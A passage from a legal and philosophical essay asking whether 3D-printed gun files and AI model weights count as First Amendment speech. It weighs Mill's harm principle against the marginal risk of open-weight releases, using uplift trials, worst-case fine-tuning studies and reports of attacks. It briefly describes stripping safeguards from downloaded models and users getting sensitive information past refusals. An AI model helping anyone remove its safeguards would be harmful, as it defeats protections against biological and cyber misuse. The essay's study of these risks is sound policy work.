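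The plaintiffs thought the judges had avoided the question. Cody Wilson, the director of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News Service that the company had described the files and what they did (*Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026). The Second Amendment Foundation blamed "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies" in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026). The foundation's explanation is unfair to Shipp, who had offered the plaintiffs a chance to fix the deficiencies, but it describes the court's decision more accurately than Everytown's headline does.

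### The same file in a seminar and at a printer

Suppose a professor in New Jersey emails a CAM file of the Liberator to the students in her seminar on weapons and the law. They open the model and argue about whether a plastic barrel would survive a shot and whether any state could keep such a file off the internet. That evening she emails the same file to a neighbour who owns a 3D printer and wants a pistol.

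| What a court considers | Email to the seminar | Email to the printer's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | A CAM file, ready for a printer | The same |
| Use in context | Students examine and criticise the model | The neighbour loads it into his printer |
| Who communicates with whom | A teacher with her students | Mainly a person with a machine |
| Purpose | To explain a design and start a discussion | To make a pistol |
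| What it communicates | How the pistol works and how hard it is to control | Little that he needs to understand |

The First Amendment probably covers the email to the seminar but probably not the one to the neighbour. New Jersey's law prohibits both if nobody involved is a licensed manufacturer, because its only test is whether the file can be used to print a gun.

If the state prosecuted the professor for the email to her neighbour, she would probably have no First Amendment defence. For the email to the seminar, a court would go on to consider whether the state's reasons were good enough, and she could still lose. Any student with access to a 3D printer could use the file to print the pistol, and the state might argue that pictures of the design would have served the class as well.

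The expressive-use test is harder to apply if the sender and the recipient want different things from the file. A student may want only to print it, and the neighbour may spend a week studying the design first. Krause mentioned both the writer and the user of code but didn't say whose use decides the matter. The problem is worse on a public website, where the publisher offers one file to everyone and often doesn't know what they want it for.

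### The challengers' petition and New Jersey's defence

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the challengers petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. The docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond on 18 September. The Court requested a response six days later, and the state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November. By 2 December the justices had not announced whether they would take the case. Their request suggests that at least one of them was interested, but the Court often declines cases after requesting a response.

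Blackman and Flores accept that what code does may justify regulating it. They object to considering its function when deciding whether the First Amendment covers it at all, because a publisher can lose at that stage before the government has given any reason for the restriction. They argue that the Supreme Court treats incitement as speech even though it can cause violence, and asks when the government may punish it. They add that the Court has refused to exclude films, the internet or video games from the First Amendment merely because they were new.

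The comparison with incitement doesn't help them much. A speaker who incites a crowd uses words, and nobody doubts that words express something. But the Supreme Court already puts the burden on people who claim that their conduct expresses an idea. Krause quoted that rule from *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), a case about protesters who wanted to sleep in parks near the White House. The disagreement is about whether sending someone code is more like speaking to them or more like sleeping in a park.

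Blackman and Flores have a better practical objection, that publishers may need to supply something close to an expert's technical report before the case has properly begun. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) was filed in a Florida lawsuit against San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general. Two weeks after Krause's ruling, the judge in that case called her approach "persuasive" and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs hadn't pleaded enough facts to apply it. A publisher who needs a quick answer might not get one. But Defense Distributed was not taken by surprise, because Shipp had told it what was missing.

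The petition also claims that the ruling conflicts with other appeals courts' decisions, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. Blackman and Flores say the Third Circuit openly rejected *Junger* and departed from *Corley* and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). In *Green*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., remarked that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed that writing and communicating code is protected speech, although nobody in that case disputed First Amendment coverage.

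The ruling conflicts with *Junger*, at least for source code. The First Amendment automatically covers someone who posts source code in Ohio, but someone who posts it in New Jersey must show an expressive use. The ruling conflicts less with *Corley*, because the Second Circuit also asked whom the code addressed and whether that person could understand it.

The challengers ask in their petition whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further proof of expressiveness. Calling the code "communicative" assumes much of what is in dispute. Krause would presumably cover code that people are using to communicate ideas, but she faulted the plaintiffs for not showing that anybody was using these files that way. The challengers might not win even under *Junger*, since that case was about source code and a CAM file may be something else.

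New Jersey publicly defends the law by pointing to who could get the guns. Jennifer Davenport, the state's attorney general, said after the ruling that if the company had its way, felons and domestic abusers could get "an untraceable gun" without a background check. Everytown Law adds that criminals have used printed guns in armed robberies and that children as young as 14 have made them. It also argues that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the files is to let people make guns.

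The argument about purpose bears directly on Krause's test. The arguments about robbers and children would matter only if a court found the files covered and then asked whether the state had good enough reasons to restrict them, a question neither Shipp nor the Third Circuit reached. New Jersey might well win at that stage too, since keeping guns from people who may not own them is an important interest. The challengers could reply that the law also stops the professor from emailing the file to her seminar.

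### How the test compares with Mill's

For both Krause and Mill, how an item should be treated depends on who receives it and what they are likely to do with it. Mill would treat the same sentence about corn dealers differently in a newspaper and in front of a mob, and Krause's test can give different results for the same file in a seminar and at a printer.

But Mill presumes that speech is immune from punishment, so anyone who wants to punish the speaker has to show circumstances that remove the immunity, such as the presence of a mob. Under Krause's approach, code isn't covered as speech until the publisher shows circumstances that bring it under coverage, such as its use in a seminar.

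Whether anybody instigated harm is also irrelevant to her test. The First Amendment would cover the man with the placard outside the corn dealer's house, because he is plainly communicating an opinion to other people. An American court would then use *Brandenburg* to decide whether the state could punish him.

If the professor's email to her neighbour is not covered under Krause's test, New Jersey can punish her without showing that the neighbour is dangerous. Under the harm principle, the state would have to justify the punishment by the harm it prevents. The professor did not urge anyone to shoot, which would rule out instigation, but Mill would still want to know how likely people who print untraceable pistols were to use them to hurt others.

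## Whether model weights express anything

If the New Jersey professor projected her gun file on the classroom wall, her students would see a pistol, but a language model's weights would show them only screen after screen of decimals. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that an open-weight release is speech. American law hasn't settled the matter. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called it unclear at the end of October 2026.

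### Three weights and a trillion

Some weights are easy to read. Suppose a spam filter has three of them: 2, 1 and −5. It adds 2 points each time the word "free" appears in an email and 1 point for each exclamation mark, then subtracts 5 if the sender is in the user's address book. Emails that score above 4 go to the spam folder. A charity that isn't in the address book writes "Free soup on Sunday! Free parking!" That email scores 6, so it goes to spam.

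Anyone who sees the three numbers can argue about them. A critic might say that the filter is too strict with emails from charities and propose cutting the first weight from 2 to 1, which would lower the soup email's score to 4 and put it in the inbox. People could have this argument even if nobody had chosen the numbers and a computer had found them by training on old emails.

Reading the weights of a trillion-weight model at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the model could hack into a water plant's systems. A single weight in a large model rarely stands for anything a person could name, and the model's abilities come from enormous numbers of weights working together.

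But legibility can't be the whole test. The First Amendment covers a film on DVD even though nobody can read the pits on the disc. Courts have also treated aeronautical charts as products, although pilots read them easily. Copyright law briefly had a legibility test. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls didn't copy the songs they played, because people couldn't read the holes as music. Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the next year.

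Legibility affects what people can do with a file. A critic can print the spam filter's three weights in an article about unfair filtering, and readers will follow the point. An email provider that installs the same weights on its server is only sorting mail. Nobody can make a point by printing a trillion weights, so people who download them mostly run them, as the email provider does.

### The case against coverage

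The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was one of the first to argue at length that weights aren't speech. Civil-society groups had warned the US government that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) replied that they had misread *Bernstein*. He compared the source code of a toy model with a list of weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't find any meaning in the list. People use weights mainly to make a computer run the model. He accepted that speech and non-speech lie on a spectrum without a clear dividing line, but thought weights fell "comfortably" on the non-speech side.

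In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, then applied the argument to a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. A developer probably couldn't have taken those precautions after publishing the weights, so the bill would have prevented some open-weight releases. The three professors argued that weights will almost never be anyone's expression, because no person writes them or can read them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on the argument.

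Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover the programs that train and run an AI model, because engineers write those programs, study them in graduate courses and discuss them with one another. They don't expect it to cover the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They compare the programs to a skyscraper's architectural plans, which are expressive, and the weights to its structural plans, which include the lift shafts and fire exits and are functional. This comparison is confusing, because engineers and builders use structural plans to communicate too, and weights are more like the finished building.

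Mark and Scher also liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit found not to be expressive, but the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on object code. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion about weights without that comparison. They argue that people don't use weights to communicate, so distributing them is conduct rather than speech.

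The argument that weights express nothing because nobody writes them is weaker than it looks. A photographer doesn't place each speck of colour in a photograph, and Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. The Lawfare article relies on a Supreme Court test under which expressive conduct must convey a "particularized message" that viewers would probably understand. But in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Court said that expression doesn't need a narrow message, and gave Pollock's paintings as an example.

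The claim that nobody can read weights doesn't settle whether they express anything, because nobody can read a DVD directly either, and a DVD holds a film. The claim that people use weights mainly to run machines is harder to answer. Pollock made his paintings for people to look at, and a DVD player shows the film that the director made. But someone who runs a model gets a response to their own request, which the developer may never have imagined.

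### Weights as a record of what people wrote

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues that language models deserve the strongest protection available. He starts from the distinction computer scientists draw between instructions and data. The programs that run a model are instructions, while its weights are data. In a language model, the weights record patterns in an enormous collection of human writing, which the First Amendment covers. Nearly all electronic speech also takes an encoded form that people can't read, such as pulses of light in a cable, but it is still speech. Paradis concludes that language models should have no less protection "than the sum of their parts". He leaves out models trained on protein structures or the moves of a board game.

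Mark and Scher would protect the programs but not the weights, whereas Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on the weights and only intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on most of the programs.

Paradis is right that encoding speech doesn't turn it into something else. But people encode a song so that others can hear it. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) points out that a language model sometimes reproduces passages of its training text word for word, but hardly anyone downloads a model to read those passages. Paradis acknowledges that weights abstract from the original text far more than ordinary compression does, but replies that existing law gives no reason why this should matter. The Third Circuit has since given a reason in the case of code, by making First Amendment coverage depend on how people use the code.

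The distinction between data and instructions may not help much either. Defense Distributed told the Third Circuit that its gun files "do not self-execute" and were "mere information stores". The court still held that the company had not shown that the First Amendment covered the files.

The argument is weaker still for release C. Developers now train models partly by trial and error, giving them tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. If the laboratory trained C that way on simulated water plants, much of what makes C dangerous came from practice at breaking into them, and no author wrote it down.

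### The developer as editor

A newspaper editor who writes nothing still expresses something by choosing what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies do much the same when they choose and rank posts, though it didn't need to say so because it sent the cases back to the lower courts on other grounds. Paradis extends this reasoning to the people who select a model's training texts. He notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce starkly different results from one trained only on MSNBC's.

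In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) adds the developer's training goals and its rules about what the model should refuse. He recalls that in early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator kept producing pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google because they understood that Google controlled the pictures.

Barthold is writing about outputs, which can reflect editorial choices that aren't in the weights. In his example, according to Paradis, Google seems to have caused the problem by rewording users' requests behind the scenes. If so, someone who had obtained only the weights wouldn't have received that editorial choice.

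Other choices do end up in the weights, and a law aimed at those choices should worry any court. Paradis describes how Chinese officials audit models' training data and answers, and how developers remove problematic material and keep lists of sensitive keywords, such as "Winnie the Pooh". If Congress required American developers to do that, it would be censoring them. Even the Lawfare article on SB 1047 agrees that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

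A law against releasing models that can break into water plants is different because it doesn't depend on anyone's views. The laboratory may have thought hard about which abilities to train into C, but that doesn't make those abilities speech, any more than a locksmith's careful work makes a key speech.

### People who want to use the model

The best argument for constitutional limits on restricting weights rests on the rights of the people who want to use them. The Supreme Court has often protected a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book he might not have known about, because booksellers afraid of punishment would stock fewer books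 for everyone. Barthold concludes that the government can't evade this right by restricting AI companies instead of their users. The EFF similarly argues that free expression requires access to AI models as tools.

This argument works even if weights express nothing. Minnesota put a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used in bulk. Ink has no message, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the tax because of its effect on the press. A ban on language models intended to stop people from writing pamphlets with them would be open to the same objection.

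Rozenshtein agrees that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody can read its object code. But he says most people don't need the weights, because they can use a model on its developer's servers. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that courts protect tools for expression less than speech itself, often applying intermediate scrutiny.

Hosted access isn't always a good substitute for having the weights. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a company's servers, the company can read her requests, and her government may demand them. She may also lack a credit card the company accepts. A downloaded model avoids both problems. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents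 that activists need, so his argument requires access to fairly capable models.

The First Amendment generally doesn't protect foreign citizens abroad, so his dissident probably couldn't rely on it. But an American journalist protecting a source could, and her need is much the same. If Congress banned all open-weight releases, I expect a court would take her claim seriously. A ban on C alone would be much easier to defend, because the journalist doesn't need a tool for breaking into water plants to write her story and could download many other models.

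### Scientific data and acts of protest

Someone could also defend weights as scientific data. Readings from an earthquake sensor mean nothing to most people, but a ban on publishing them would look like censorship of science. Rozenshtein rejects this comparison because people use sensor readings to describe the world, whereas they use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

That is true of most downloads but not all. Suppose a university group publishes a paper on how a small model learns to add, and posts the weights so that other researchers can check the result. The weights are then evidence for a claim in the paper, and a ban on posting them would interfere with a scientific argument. The group could hardly say the same of a chatbot model that it posted for public use without a paper. The Third Circuit has refused to treat all information as speech, so the scientific-data argument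 probably has to depend on how researchers use the particular file.

A release can also be a protest. If the laboratory posted C on the morning Congress voted on a licensing bill, with a note that read "You can't license arithmetic", everyone would understand the message. Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would apply in such a case, but thinks the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare safety rules for AI to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may enforce even against protesters who want to burn an effigy. The laboratory could make the same point by posting a harmless model.

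### A chatbot's answers and the file behind them

Much of the legal writing on AI and free speech is about the text or images a model outputs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with its chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. The judge was "not prepared", at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the case settled with the question unresolved (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

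Commentators disagree about what the answer should have been. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech and users have little or no right to receive it. Barthold thinks readers have a right to information whatever its source. Mark and Scher take a middle position and argue that the output is usually protected as the amplified speech of the person using the model.

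None of these positions decides whether weights are speech. A court could protect everything a chatbot writes and still find that its weights express nothing, just as a printing press isn't speech even though the newspapers it prints are. Weights could also express something when the output doesn't, for example if a researcher published a tiny model to illustrate a claim about training and the model produced only gibberish.

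Release C's outputs would get less protection than a chatbot's in any case. Most of them are commands to the water plant's computers, and *Corley* held that commands to a computer are never protected speech. Barthold's argument about readers doesn't apply to these commands because no one reads them.

### How much interpretability researchers can read

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein supported their claim that nobody can read weights with an example from interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. They said leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to interpret a medium-sized model.

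Researchers can interpret weights better in small models. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers on a scale that starts over after 113, as a clock does after 12. They found that the network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with trigonometry, a method nobody had taught it. People can also edit weights in a limited way. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

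Researchers have found patterns inside large models that correspond to recognisable ideas, and they have become better at translating parts of a model's activity into words. Weights are therefore no longer entirely unreadable, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and say everything the model can do.

This weakens one of the arguments against coverage, but it does little to show that weights are speech. Interpretability researchers mostly learn about a model by running it and measuring what happens inside, much as a biologist can learn a lot from a cell even though nobody is using it to communicate with her. Kerr's padlock raises the same difficulty, since people can learn from an object even if it isn't a message.

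The research matters more for one group of users, interpretability researchers. Bernstein did well because he could show that cryptographers explained their ideas to each other in source code. If interpretability researchers exchange weights to show one another a mechanism they have found, they could give a court similar evidence about their own use. That evidence would show little about the other people who download the same file. If a future tool could translate all of C into a readable manual, the manual would be speech, but most people would still want the file in order to run it.

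### Release C under the expressive-use test

If New Jersey made it a crime to post the weights of any model that can break into industrial computers, a laboratory that challenged the law in court would have to satisfy the Third Circuit's expressive-use test.

The file's technical nature doesn't help the laboratory. Weights are neither source code nor object code, and Atkinson and colleagues say that models aren't made of code at all. The Third Circuit noted that different file formats could raise different issues, so a judge wouldn't have to classify weights as either kind of code. But however she classified them, people seldom use weights to explain anything.

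The way people use C is worse for the laboratory's case. A typical user loads the file, names a target and waits. The user is communicating with a machine, which then sends commands to other machines to get into the plant. The laboratory could say that C communicates how vulnerable water plants are, but its paper, release B, already does that in words, and most people who run C would learn only whether the attack had worked.

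The laboratory's best chance would be to plead the details that Defense Distributed left out. It could name the researchers who want to study how the model acquired its skill, explain what they would look for in the weights, and attach papers that depended on similar files. A court might then find that the First Amendment covers those researchers' use. New Jersey could reply that the laboratory doesn't need to post the weights publicly because it can send them to the researchers privately, if the law allows that.

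Under the present test, the laboratory would therefore probably either fail to get coverage for a public release of C or get it for a few researchers and then lose under intermediate scrutiny. It would have a stronger case for an ordinary chat model, because many people use one to write and to look things up.

The Supreme Court could drop the test if it takes the gun case. But even under the rule Defense Distributed proposes, the laboratory would have to persuade a judge that C's weights are communicative, and perhaps that they are code.

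### Mill's reasons applied to weights

Mill grants immunity to opinions, and a model's weights are a trillion numbers that nobody can believe or deny. Claims about a model, such as the claim that C can break into a water plant, are opinions and keep their immunity even if the file of weights has none.

Two of Mill's reasons for free discussion, that a suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, therefore don't apply directly to weights. But weights can help people find out which opinions about AI are true. Mill wrote that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" is what justifies us in acting on it. If a developer says its model won't help anyone make a weapon, outsiders can test that claim on a hosted model only under the developer's terms, and the developer can close their accounts or replace the model during a study.

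Researchers who have the weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model a year later. They can also measure what happens inside it, or remove its refusal behavior and see which dangerous abilities remain. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) lists the freedom to inspect and modify a model among the benefits of open weights. The companies that signed it have a commercial interest, but they are right about this benefit.

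Open models are also good enough to be worth studying. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at carrying out cyberattacks.

This gives a follower of Mill a good reason to want outside researchers to have model weights, but a weaker reason to want C's weights released to everyone. A few independent teams could check the laboratory's claims about C without a public release. But if the laboratory chose those teams, it could leave out its harshest critics.

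Mill would also have worried about a few companies answering most people's questions. In his last chapter he opposes general state education because he sees it as a way of "moulding people to be exactly like one another", and he would accept state schools only as one of many competing experiments. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. If nearly all of these users relied on three or four hosted models, the editorial choices of the companies running them could have the kind of influence that Mill would have opposed in a ministry of education.

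Open weights reduce that influence but don't remove it. A school or a newspaper can retrain a model to suit itself, and no company can withdraw the copy it already has. But Hedlin reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so people who use them unchanged may be getting the Chinese government's editorial choices instead. The argument also applies only to general-purpose models, so publishing C would not increase the variety of opinion.

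Weights also do things, and Mill treated useful articles that can do harm separately from opinions. He discusses poisons under trade, where he objects to bans on selling something because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. That argument fits weights better than his defence of opinions does. Like the American argument from users' rights, it doesn't depend on weights expressing anything.

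On this view, a ban on releasing a harmless model wrongs the people who wanted to use it. C is harder, because society may act to prevent attacks on water plants, but Mill would still treat the loss to water companies that have a lawful use for C as a reason against the ban.

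## Who receives a release and how likely harm is to follow

Under the harm principle, the case for restricting release C depends on how likely people are to use it to attack water plants. Two parts of Mill's test bear on this because they depend on facts: the circumstances of an utterance and, from the footnote on tyrants, whether it has a probable connection to a harmful act.

### Four ways to release the same capability

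A laboratory that has found a way to break into water treatment plants could describe it in a journal article. It could instead let a few vetted users run a model that can carry out the break-in, sell access to the model on its own servers, or publish the weights.

| Form of release | Audience | Delay before use | Ability to withdraw | Knowledge of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Mostly specialists, though anyone may read it | Often weeks, while a reader gets the method to work | A journal can retract it, but copies survive | Almost none |
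| Access for vetted users | A short list | Minutes | Yes | Names, employers and purposes |
| Paid hosted access | Anyone who can open an account | Minutes | Yes | Payment details and requests, but not always true identities |
| Open download | Anyone with suitable hardware | Hours or days, to set the model up | No | None |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

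The same episode shows how little a hosting company may know about its customers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A developer can also use several of these forms in turn. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework, released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

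### What an open download shares with the mob

Mill's mob is angry, gathered in one place and within reach of its target, and the speaker can see all of this. None of this is true of a journal article's readers. Vetted users resemble the mob only in that the laboratory knows exactly who they are. Vetted access is therefore the safest form of release if the laboratory picks engineers at water companies, but the most incriminating if it knowingly picks criminals.

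Paid access to a model can start to resemble Mill's mob case partway through a session, when a customer asks the model to break into a specific plant. The target is within reach, the attack could begin in minutes, and the developer can see the request if it looks.

Posting a file for open download doesn't address an assembled crowd or urge anyone to do anything, but it makes the file available to every would-be attacker, and the laboratory can't recall it. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can't admit some users and exclude others. They divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with about as much money and expertise as the developer. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a skilled team can pass its altered copy to people who couldn't have made one. The cost of hardware gives some protection,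 because the largest open models need a lot of computing power.

A release can reach many people and be impossible to recall and still belong with Mill's press case. A newspaper that calls corn dealers thieves may reach everyone in the county who is prone to violence, and its editor can't recall the copies. Mill still protects the newspaper, and on Howard's reading this is because others have time to answer it before anyone acts.

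Water companies would respond to release C with repairs rather than an answer, so the relevant delay is the time they have before attackers start using the model. If the laboratory publishes C on the day it discovers the weaknesses, the companies have no head start. In that respect the release is closer to the mob case, even though no crowd has gathered outside a plant.

### Calculating marginal risk

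Marginal risk is the probability of harm with the release minus the probability of harm without it:

marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without the release)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people will try to attack a water plant this year. Each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success without a capable model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with one. If none of them has such a model, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^100, or about 2.0%. If releasing C gives all of them such a model, the chance is 1 − (999/1,000)^100, or about 9.5%. The marginal risk of releasing C is 7.5 percentage points.

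Suppose that an equally capable model is already public and that 90 of the 100 attackers have it. The chance of a successful attack is then about 8.8% before the laboratory releases C. Releasing C equips the other ten attackers and raises the chance to 9.5%. The marginal risk falls to about 0.7 percentage points, although C is as dangerous as before.

This method can make every release in a series look harmless. Ten releases that each add 0.7 points add 7 points in total. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

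Marginal risk also differs from Mill's probable connection. It helps a legislator work out whether restricting a release would prevent harm, while probable connection concerns whether a particular person's words contributed to a harm that has already happened. If two men outside the corn dealer's house are both about to shout that he starves the poor, the one who shouts first adds little to the danger, since the other would have shouted anyway, but Mill would hardly excuse him for that reason.

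### Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

Nobody knows the real probability that a release will lead to harm, so researchers estimate parts of it. Some of the most careful work is in biology, because many people fear that AI could help someone without training make a dangerous virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves the main steps in making a virus, using a harmless one, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed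 the core steps, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The AI group got further through many of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Few people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core steps.

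*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

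*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares these studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This fits the laboratory trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. But novices may also get better at using AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

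Neither study measures the marginal risk of an open-weight release, because both compared AI with an ordinary internet search. A study of that risk should give the comparison group the best AI already available. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards, so an attacker without open weights might still get a good deal of help from a hosted model.

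People can also now download a stronger model than either group of novices used. Stout reports that even sceptics rated Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, roughly level with the best public models of early 2026.

### Tests of particular open models

OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether hostile users could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of biological or cyber risk, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

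*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and tried to make the model as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Overall, the altered model scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level. In biology, it was level with or slightly better than the leading open models. In hacking, it failed every test on a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints.

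This kind of study can show much more about a particular release than a general trial can, because it tests what an attacker could make of the actual weights. But the comparison with other open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues didn't also try to make those models more dangerous, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. The hacking result is also out of date, because open models now follow closed ones closely at cyberattacks.

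Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using K3. An expert scored the plans and gave zero to nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users. The average was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but one K3 user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

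Comparing Beam with an existing open model is the right way to measure marginal risk, but the trial is far too small. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. Yet a single successful person could cause a pandemic, so the K3 user who scored 56 matters more than the nineteen others. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so it is unclear how close that user's plan came to working.

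The company's other tests show how much the choice of baseline matters. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, well above the reference score of 31% for human experts. But four other open models scored at least 60%, so on this test Beam adds almost nothing to what people could already download.

But the baseline keeps rising. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in 2025, and Reflection AI compared Beam with the newer Kimi K3 in 2026. Because each release can raise the baseline for the next, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

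### Filtering out hazardous material before training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available for open weights. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted later attempts to make them dangerous far better than models given safeguards after training. The filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later.

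OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training text, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. These findings may be compatible, because halving the material on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

Studies can show that filtering works in some models, but finding out whether it has worked in a particular release requires trying to restore the missing ability, much as Wallace and colleagues did. Filtering would probably help less with C, because breaking into computers depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

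### Reports of actual attacks

Incident reports, unlike tests, can show whether people actually misuse open models. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, published a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated hacking software designed for testing defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give people unauthorised access to hosted models.

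The NCSC's findings are strong evidence that attackers already misuse open models, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without them. Martin gives no figure for how many attackers used open models instead of resold access, and someone who lost one might switch to the other. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A water company that follows good practice may therefore face much less risk than one that doesn't.

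In mid-2026, a commentary in Lawfare said that open models were making expert attackers faster but couldn't carry out a fully automated campaign on request. Release C can do that, at least against water plants, so evidence about those models gives only limited reassurance about C.

### Benefits to defenders and researchers

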